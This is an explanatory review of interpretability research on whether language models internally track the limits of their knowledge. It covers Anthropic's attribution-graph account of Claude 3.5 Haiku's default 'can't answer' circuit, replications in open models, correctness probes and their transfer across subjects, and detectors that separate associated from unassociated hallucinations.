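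Even that wording assumes that the features reflect what the model can recall. They might instead reflect only that a name is familiar from the training text. Brzezinka raises this reservation about the Polish results, since a model can represent that an entity exists without holding any usable facts about it. Familiarity and recall usually occur together, and the labels Ferrando and colleagues used can't separate them, because the entities for which a model gets several attributes right are mostly ones whose names appear often in its training text.

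## How does such a signal lead to an answer or to "I don't know"?

The entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found do not show how a signal at a name leads to an answer or an abstention. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a partial account of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features influenced one another when Haiku answered a question about a person and when it declined to.

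### How an attribution graph works

A sparse autoencoder describes hidden states, but not the computation that turns one into the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a related network, a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the reproduced MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. As with an autoencoder, training penalizes both errors and the number of active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

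Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose parts researchers can often interpret. It is an imperfect copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the likeliest next token for 50% of test prompts. (The test left out easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, and cases where the original was wrong.)

To study a single prompt, researchers build a closer copy of the model, called a local replacement model, that works only for that prompt. It reuses the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt and adds error terms to correct for any difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output. Its output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

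An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If w is negative, s inhibits t. The weights of all the arrows into t add up, and t becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and sacrifices about a fifth of the behavior that the graph explains. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

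Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general. The other starts at Jordan's name, promotes basketball and inhibits football. If the name were unfamiliar, we would expect only the first path to contribute much, making the names of sports more likely without strongly favoring any one of them.

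A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The way they apply these changes guarantees some of the predicted effects on features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the output.

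Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information moved from a name to the end of the prompt but not why attention moved it. This matters for knowledge limits because, in Gemma 2 2B, the entity features changed how strongly later tokens attended to the name. An attribution graph would miss this effect even if it occurred in Haiku.

### "Can't answer" as the default

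When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. A sport is a sensible continuation even after an unfamiliar name. When they asked the question as a user would and requested a one-word answer, the response was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The same weights produced both responses, so something about the conversational format must have changed the outcome.

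The graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports still push the model toward naming a sport, as they presumably did in the bare text. The stronger pathway centers on a group of "can't answer" features, which in other texts activate when the assistant corrects a user's premise or says it has too little information.

Two groups of features activate the "can't answer" features. The first group fires on almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that "can't answer" is therefore on by default, before the model has processed anything specific about the question. The second group consists of unfamiliar-name features, which receive input from the pieces of Batkin's name and from a feature for first names in general. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

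Something must switch the default off when Haiku does have an answer. To find out what, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku the same question about Michael Jordan and traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features. Haiku replied "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features related to Jordan activated groups of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

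Experiments that activated or suppressed features support this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku stopped apologizing and named a sport. Lindsey and colleagues describe the choice as seemingly random and give chess as one example, while *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says the model quite consistently chose chess. Either way, the intervention removed the doubt without supplying a fact. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

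### How a familiar name produces a false answer

Lindsey and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher on the Anthropic team, it said that it could not confidently name one.

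The Batson response came from much the same circuit as the Batkin one. Features for unfamiliar names were active, "known answer" features were not, and the "can't answer" features led Haiku to decline. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, Haiku made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention.

In the Karpathy response, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the features for unfamiliar names and for "can't answer". When the researchers substantially suppressed the "known" features, both inhibited groups became more active and Haiku eventually declined to name a paper.

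The simplified calculation in this table uses invented numbers to show how a weak recognition signal could be enough. Each entry is an activation times a connection strength, and the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 3.

| Question about | From the conversation format | From an unfamiliar name | From "known" features | Total | "Can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0 | 9 | On |
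| Michael Jordan | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 4 × (−2) = −8 | −2 | Off |
| Andrej Karpathy | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | 2 | Off |

Here the "known" features are only half as active for Karpathy as for Jordan, but they still keep the total below the threshold. If an experimenter halves their activation again, the total rises to 4 and "can't answer" switches on. The calculation does not depend on whether the model can name one of Karpathy's papers.

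Once "can't answer" is off, the model has to produce some title. It associates Karpathy with deep learning, so a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess. The error arose because the model had some information about Karpathy but not the particular fact the user asked for. Anthropic's summary is too simple for this example, because it describes such errors as cases where the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

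Recognizing a subject is therefore different from knowing a requested fact. A switch that responds mainly to the person will give the same result for every question about that person, whether or not the model knows the answer. It should work fairly well for people the model knows nothing about and for questions about what a celebrity is famous for, but it should fail on obscure questions about familiar people. The label "known answer" is also somewhat too strong, because features with that label were active when the model did not know the answer.

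The intervention on the Karpathy question is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppressing the "known" features also made Haiku express doubt about Jordan's sport, which it normally gets right. The experiment therefore shows that Haiku needs these features to answer, whether or not the answer is right. The explanation of the error also depends on the observation that the features were active when they should not have been, which Lindsey and colleagues traced in detail for only one natural hallucination. They did not measure how many of Haiku's false answers arise this way.

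### Interventions that failed or needed force

One unexpected result was that activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The "known" features may inhibit "can't answer" more strongly than the unfamiliar-name features excite it. In the table, adding 3 to Jordan's total gives 1, which is still below the threshold. Another possibility is that the graph omits an important pathway. Lindsey and colleagues did not determine which explanation is correct.

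More generally, they had to push features far beyond their activations on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They infer that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. Similarly, setting the published entity features in Gemma 2 2B to natural values had little effect. Che and Li also provide stronger evidence for a different behavior. In Pythia-70M, a tiny open model, they swapped the natural values of 147 features involved in choosing between singular and plural verbs. The swaps reproduced about 95% of the difference between singular and plural sentences, in both directions. The interventions on Haiku show that the features can control whether it answers, but not how much its ordinary behavior depends on those features.

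The examples are also a selected sample, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. A few questions about named people don't show that Haiku handles questions about chemistry or local history the same way.

### Attempts to find the circuit in open models

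Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so they can only look for a similar circuit in other models. Several groups rebuilt the tools for this. In an August 2025 post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reported that attribution graphs on open models had reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, features for Texas linked "the state containing Dallas" to its capital, Austin. The post's other examples cover grammar, spelling and comparing numbers, but not the abstention circuit.

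One researcher working alone looked for the Haiku mechanism in Gemma 2 2B and posted the results online. The model gave basketball a probability of 73% for Michael Jordan, while its top guess for Michael Batkin was golf, at only 12%. The researcher then added 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of basketball from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6% and the output became meaningless.

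This shows that adding features from a familiar name can induce a false answer about an unfamiliar one. But the added features must have included many that represent Jordan or basketball in particular, so the intervention may have supplied the fact itself. The effect in Haiku was different, because that intervention made the model answer without indicating which sport to name.

The search for a compact circuit failed. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much. Another 106 features were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unfamiliar names. Removing these had less effect than removing random features, although the random set was apparently five times as large.

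These results are weak evidence against the Haiku circuit. The experiment could not test the central claim because it used the base version of Gemma, which was not trained as an assistant and so does not decline to answer by default. It also relied on a handful of prompts and on transcoders that treat each layer separately, and one person did the work. Vicentino contrasts the failed random control with a result from Qwen3.6-27B, where removing 200 features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than removing random ones. But that removal only induced confabulation, so passing the control did not show that the features govern when the model should abstain.

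### Other models may have a different default

Open chat models give a better comparison because they sometimes abstain. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied hidden states just before the first word of the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state along one direction in a late layer made most replies that had been wrong answers open like abstentions, though only about a third of these became real abstentions. The opposite push turned most abstentions into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins rather than whether the model can retrieve the fact. This agrees with Haiku's graph, where separate pathways promote a sport and an apology.

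But Qwen3-1.7B showed no sign of doubting by default. Kazei asked it 784 questions, of which 153 concerned obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training text. It got about two thirds of these wrong and never abstained. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that type mentioned a year. Kazei found no distinct feature for confabulation and suggests that the model confabulates when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact.

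A larger comparison also found that abstention enters late. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each question they computed a logit margin,

Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention)

and measured how much each attention head and MLP contributed to it. A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer, and its sign matched the model's actual behavior 98% of the time. Contributions favored answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model went on to abstain. Only after that did abstention gain ground, and on 27% of unanswerable questions it didn't gain enough.

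This looks like the reverse of Haiku, where doubt comes first and recognition overrides it. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the measured contributions include only what a component adds directly to the final scores. If a "can't answer" feature in a middle layer acted through later components, its effect would appear late. Nguyen and colleagues also used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the needed information, rather than questions about obscure people. The components' roles are also less clear than their names suggest. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, apparently because the same components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

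Gemma-4-12B works more like Haiku. Brzezinka found two nearly unrelated directions in it, one for familiarity at layer 30 and one for abstention at layer 44. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal barely predicted which questions the model would decline (AUROC about 0.6), while late layers predicted this almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.98). Yet steering along the familiarity direction strongly changed how often the model abstained, so familiarity seems to feed into a separate decision about whether to abstain, which other inputs also affect.

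The familiarity signal may affect whether a model answers or abstains through several routes. Che and Li made unfamiliar names look familiar in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, which reduced abstention, and then restored the normal familiarity value at layer 15. Restoring it undid only 9% of the reduction, and only 26% in Llama 3.1 8B. If abstention depended mainly on that value, restoring it should have undone the reduction.

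Differences in training could explain why some models start from doubt and others from an attempt to answer. Anthropic trained Haiku to avoid guessing when it acts as an assistant. Kazei notes that Meta included a training stage that taught Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the training and looking for the circuit before and after, so it remains a conjecture.

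## Can a model's hidden states predict whether it will answer correctly?

A developer who only wants to predict errors can train a probe on hidden states from questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The developer doesn't need to understand the circuit that leads to an abstention or have a dictionary of features. The method also works on models that never abstain, because the labels come from grading the answers. Each label describes a single question, whereas Ferrando and colleagues labeled entities.

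### How to build a correctness probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, give a simple recipe. They asked a model thousands of questions, graded its answers, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything. They then averaged the hidden states for questions it got right (μ_true) and for questions it got wrong (μ_false). The difference between the averages is the correctness direction,

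w = μ_true − μ_false

and a new question with hidden state h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for right answers and (2, −2) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (3.5, 0). A new question with hidden state (4.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so it scores (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. The positive score means it lies on the side of the right answers.

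Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a more flexible classifier trained on a few hundred questions can find a combination that fits the labels by chance. To guard against this, Kazei compressed each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before training, using only the training questions to compute the compression. Researchers can also inflate a result by trying every layer on the test questions and reporting the best one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose their layer using 10,000 questions that they kept out of the later tests.

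The choice of test questions matters most, because a probe that works on held-back trivia may still fail on other subjects.

### Reading before or during the answer

A probe at the last token of the question can estimate only the model's chance of answering correctly, because the hidden state there is the same on every run, whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. A probe on the answer's tokens can estimate whether that particular answer is correct.

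*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared these positions in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Correctness was easiest to predict from the hidden states at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes in two chat models.

| Model and questions | Last token of question | Exact answer | Last token of reply |
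|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Using hidden states from the answer, rather than from the question alone, raises the prediction score by less than 0.1 on trivia but by at least 0.2 on math. We would expect this difference if the model begins to look up a fact when it reads a name, but calculates mostly as it writes.

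Reading the hidden states later is therefore better for catching errors, but not obviously for studying a model's knowledge of its own limits. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that a detector with access to the answer may be doing something closer to reading comprehension. It could detect that a sentence looks implausible, as it might with a sentence the model didn't write.

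### Early probes

In the first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion weights to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. To make the prediction, they added an extra output at the last token of the question. They trained all the model's weights along with this output, so the results show how well a model can learn to predict P(IK), not how well a simple probe could predict it from the hidden states the model already had.

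| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic and poorly to everything else. The predicted probabilities were often wrong on new tasks, even where the ranking was good, and were uniformly low on story passages.

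P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, not just on what the model had stored in its weights. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-weight model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%. This is sensible, but it means that such a score shows the limits of the model's stored knowledge only if the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

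Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied whether hidden states indicate that a statement is true. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 instead of 1. They trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the hidden states, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. It averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages are for the layer that scored highest in each model. Accuracy for LLaMA2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same classifier reached only 54% using representations from BERT, an older text model, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true.

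The method did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written itself. Accuracy was only 56% to 64% because the classifier accepted about 70% of the statements as true when fewer than half were. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold, reached 0.76. Resetting the threshold using some of these statements raised accuracy on the rest to as much as 71%. Wording also sometimes affected the score. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99 out of 1, but using the rare word "basketeer" instead lowered the score to 0.05. These results concern whether statements are true, so they are only indirect evidence of which questions a model can answer.

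Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a probe to predict what share of questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, given the entity's name rather than a question. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and the probe used the hidden states at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way up. The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each.

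For six models, from GPT-2 XL to two with 13 billion weights, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, so the name alone accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

That comparison understates how well fame predicts accuracy, because page views are very unevenly distributed. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that they also tried using the logarithm of page views. The probe usually still did better, but in predicting the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, fame's score rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66.

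In their most useful experiment, they trained LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities. The probe's scores for those entities then rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The entities' fame had not changed, so the scores reflected something about the model. But the training both taught the model facts and made the names more familiar to it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

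### Transfer to other subjects

The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found gives the clearest recent evidence on transfer. They trained it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and tested it on other material without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges below cover all six models.

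| Test questions | Probe (AUROC) | Text of question only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School math word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On more trivia questions, the text classifier predicted correctness better than the probe for five of the six models. It could learn which kinds of trivia question the models tend to get wrong. That was less useful for questions about birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals, where the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond the question itself about whether the model will answer correctly, and that some of this information carries over from one factual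 subject to another.

Finding the direction also took little data. About 160 trivia questions gave a robust result, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The direction was most consistent across datasets in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, but one large model is not enough to establish that consistency increases with size.

The direction learned from trivia clearly failed to predict correctness on word problems. A direction trained on word problems worked fairly well on other word problems, so the hidden states do contain some relevant information, but it doesn't lie along the trivia direction. Even among factual datasets, directions learned from the smaller ones were mostly at right angles to one another. A direction trained on one narrow subject can pick up features of that subject that happen to correlate with correct answers.

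Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Across different skills, the probes predicted correctness no better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined single units instead of directions. It trained classifiers on units associated with hallucination in each of six subject areas and tested each classifier on all six, in five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The units associated with hallucination were largely different in different areas.

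A more elaborate type of probe has transferred better to new kinds of questions. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia scored 5 to 16 points lower on conversational questions and questions about entities than probes trained on those questions directly. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on how common errors are, so they can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

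### How much the question gives away

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the most extreme scores for Mistral 7B's answers about birth years. The highest-scoring correct answers were about Darwin and Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, whose birth the model placed in 1892 instead of 1882. The researchers interpret the direction as a measure of confidence. Replies of "I don't know" scored even lower than wrong answers, which fits this interpretation. But the examples would look much the same if the direction tracked how famous the person was.

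A probe can also score well by recognizing the type of question. Seo and colleagues measured this with a text encoder that has only 22.7 million weights and no information about what Llama 3 8B knows. Using only the question, it predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Several shortcuts make this possible. A model may be better at science than history, and yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some answer keys are also incomplete. For example, only "physics" counts as Daniel Bernoulli's field, and any other correct answer counts as a hallucination.

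They then separated the subject areas in the training and test questions of ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts.

| Predictor | AUROC, same subjects | AUROC, unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, predicting Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Probe on the 70B Llama | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The drop was no smaller in the larger model. Yet in the 8B model, the probe's lead over the text encoder grew from 6 points to 13. Hidden states seem to add information, but much less than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests. These probes were small neural networks, so a linear probe might behave somewhat differently.

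Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over the small encoder as a measure of the model's self-awareness. This assumes the encoder captures everything useful in the question, and a stronger encoder would probably reduce the lead.

Kadavath and colleagues had approached the same problem by comparing two models on identical questions. Both had 12 billion weights but had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but the differences are only 5 to 7 points, which suggests that P(IK) depended largely on how hard a question is for models in general. Even a model-specific score could reflect the strength of an association rather than the truth of the answer.

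### Invented names in long answers

Most of this work uses questions with one short answer, but people often ask for several paragraphs, where true and invented details appear together. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as the model writes them. They collected long answers from several models and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. A linear probe near the top of the network scored every token, and each entity received the highest score among its tokens.

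The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The version in the second column also trained small additions to the model's weights, called LoRA adapters, so it no longer read the original hidden states.

| Test material | Linear probe (AUROC) | With adapters (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
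| Math solutions, not in training | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The 8B Llama did nearly as well. The medical result is strong evidence of transfer across subjects. The math result is harder to interpret because each solution's score was the highest score among its tokens. A longer solution has more chances to include a high-scoring token, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones, where they lost less than 0.05, than from short answers to long ones, where they stayed about 0.10 behind.

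An AUROC of 0.90 is less useful in practice than it sounds. The best detector caught 72% of the invented entities at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. If a tenth of the entities in a text were invented, it would correctly flag 72 out of every 1,000 entities and wrongly flag 90, so most of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also used a detector to stop Llama 3.3 70B partway through doubtful answers to hard factual questions. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but meaningfully reducing hallucination meant losing about half of the correct answers.

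Errors in the labels also limit the results. In a controlled test, the labeling process caught 81% of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as hallucinated when the search found too little information, so it could mark a true but obscure detail as invented. A probe trained on these labels may learn in part to detect obscurity.

Detectors built on one model also worked on text written by another, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal AUROC. This is useful for monitoring, but it weakens the case that the detectors measure a model's awareness of its own guessing, because a model reading another model's text has not guessed anything. More likely, much of the signal reflects how well a name fits what the reading model has learned, and models trained on similar text have similar gaps in their knowledge.

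### Code and reasoning

A probe that reads a model's hidden states before it answers can predict correctness outside factual recall if the probe is trained on the right task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over 50 random splits of the tasks. Because prompt length tends to correlate with whether the model succeeds, the study removed from each hidden state whatever a linear function of length could explain. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.66. The splits tested the probe on new tasks from the same collection, but not on a new kind of programming.

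There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues included a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, but prompted it like the other models, so its results reveal little about reasoning at length.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to read the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT 48 tokens into its reasoning. This model passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among 412 answers whose opening tokens had not yet stated a result, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the visible text. Only 45 of these answers were wrong, so the improvement is a rough estimate, with a range of 0.13 to 0.37.

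Most of that advantage disappeared when the study used a stronger predictor on the same text. A language model fine-tuned on the visible reasoning predicted success across questions about as well as the hidden states did. The hidden states still carried some signal when the study compared two answers to the same question, where differences in difficulty between questions cannot help.

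## Do these signals track knowledge, or something that usually accompanies it?

A detector can predict a model's errors well without measuring what the model knows. Most wrong answers in these studies concern obscure subjects, so a detector that responded only to obscurity would usually be right. Cheang and colleagues made this challenge most directly, in a paper from October 2025 that they revised in 2026. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that these states look much the same whether what it recalls is true or false.

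### Wrong answers with and without recall

Cheang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can get a birthplace wrong. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". They call this an unassociated hallucination, because the model has learned no strong link between the name and the answer. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace relies on a strong link, so they call this an associated hallucination. Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy may be another associated hallucination.

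The Obama case is only an illustration. The experiments covered people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They left out questions about places because a city and a country can both be correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues drew 12,293 such prompts from Wikidata and gave them to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q the distribution after it, and M the average of the two, the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

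JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a model gives "Karl" an 80% probability as the name of someone's father and puts the rest on one alternative. If blocking attention to the person's name cuts the 80% to 20%, the divergence is 0.28. If the probability was only 30% to begin with and falls to 20%, the divergence is 0.01, so the model would have given much the same answer about anyone.

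The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers and 14% of Mistral's. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. It is an average, so some correct answers must fall below it, which means they depended less on the subject than any associated hallucination did.

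### How similar the two kinds look inside the model

Correct answers and associated hallucinations looked alike at each stage of recall. In Llama, the hidden states at the subject's name had nearly the same length in both groups, while those for unassociated hallucinations were up to about 5% shorter in the middle layers. Attention in those layers also carried a large contribution from the name to the last token for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and a smaller one for unassociated hallucinations.

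The last-token hidden states of different prompts started out pointing in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. This is probably because information about a particular person pushes each state in its own direction, and when little such information arrives, the wording that the prompts share remains the main influence on that direction.

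On a standard measure of how well two groups form separate clusters, where 0 means they overlap, unassociated hallucinations and correct answers scored 0.40, while associated hallucinations and correct answers scored 0.002. The second score rules out an obvious separation but not a subtle one, since a difference along one direction among thousands would barely affect the measure.

The attention result follows partly from the labeling rule, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, because they defined associated hallucinations by the effect of blocking attention. For independent support, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and, separately, at the last token. Both interventions changed correct answers and associated hallucinations much more than unassociated ones. The test at the name isn't fully independent, because information from the name can reach the end of the prompt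 only through attention. If blocking attention changes an answer, corrupting the hidden states at the name should change it too. The lengths of the hidden states are better evidence because the labeling doesn't use them.

### Detecting the two kinds

To measure the practical effect, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

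| Information the detector used | Unassociated against correct | Associated against correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. The high scores are less impressive because page views alone (last row of the table) detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. For associated hallucinations, page views and answer probability were useless. The best probe did better than chance, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, but it still wasn't much use. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of the associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers.

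A pooled score would hide this failure. If a single detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones, its AUROC on Llama's natural mixture of errors would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89.

How often each kind of error occurs also varies with the person's popularity. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. Among those with the most, the shares were 34%, 14% and 52%. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated errors may be a substantial part of what users encounter, since users often ask about popular subjects. That is plausible, but even in the most popular group these errors were only 29% of wrong answers.

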